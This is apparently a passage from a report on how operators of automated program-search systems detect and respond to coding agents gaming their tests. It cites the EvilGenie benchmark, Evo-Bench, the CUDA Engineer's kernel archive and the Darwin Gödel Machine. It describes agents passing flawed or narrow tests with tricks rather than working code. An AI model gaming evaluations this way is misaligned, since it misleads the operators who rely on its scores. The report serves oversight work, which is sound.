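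The reviewer may be most likely to mistake a legitimate program for gaming when the program is highly original, because a new idea and a trick can both produce unfamiliar code and a sudden jump in the score. For example, skipping a calculation is good engineering if the calculation is never needed, but it is gaming if the calculation is unnecessary only in the test. The reviewer can't tell these apart from the code alone and also needs information about how people will use the program.

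Sometimes the task itself is flawed. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark that measures gaming by coding agents, includes problems whose tests require one arbitrary answer or contradict the instructions. Agents gamed these problems much more often than the others, and some were very hard to pass honestly. Rejecting the programs that game these problems would not fix the flawed tasks.

Evo-Bench reduces one kind of false alarm by penalizing a model only if protected information reaches it, so a blocked or unsuccessful search for an answer doesn't count. An operator could also have the system hold suspect programs for review instead of discarding them, so that a mistaken flag only delays a good program.

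### What remains for the operator

None of these studies had people and automatic reviewers check the same programs for gaming, so they can't show which catches more. The closest comparison is in *EvilGenie*, where GPT-5 identified seven ambiguous problems and people found two more while reading the runs. This suggests that people can find problems an automatic check misses, but these were faulty tasks, not gaming, and nobody measured how many both had missed.

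People can't read every program a search produces. The CUDA Engineer's archive holds 17,481 kernels that passed its tests, and reading them at two minutes each would take one person more than 580 hours. An automatic reviewer can check every new program before the search uses it to produce others. A person's time is better spent on the top scorers, sudden jumps in score, and a sample of the programs that the reviewer barred or approved. The outside user who exposed the CUDA Engineer's flaw needed to examine only some of the kernels.

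When operators find a trick, removing the program that uses it isn't enough if that program already has descendants. A record of ancestry like the Darwin Gödel Machine's lets operators find the descendants, run them through the corrected evaluator, and restart from programs that came before the trick. Operators also have to decide whether the program broke a rule or the rule was wrong. A kernel that is fast for only one input size is a poor fit for a general library but may suit a company that uses only that size.
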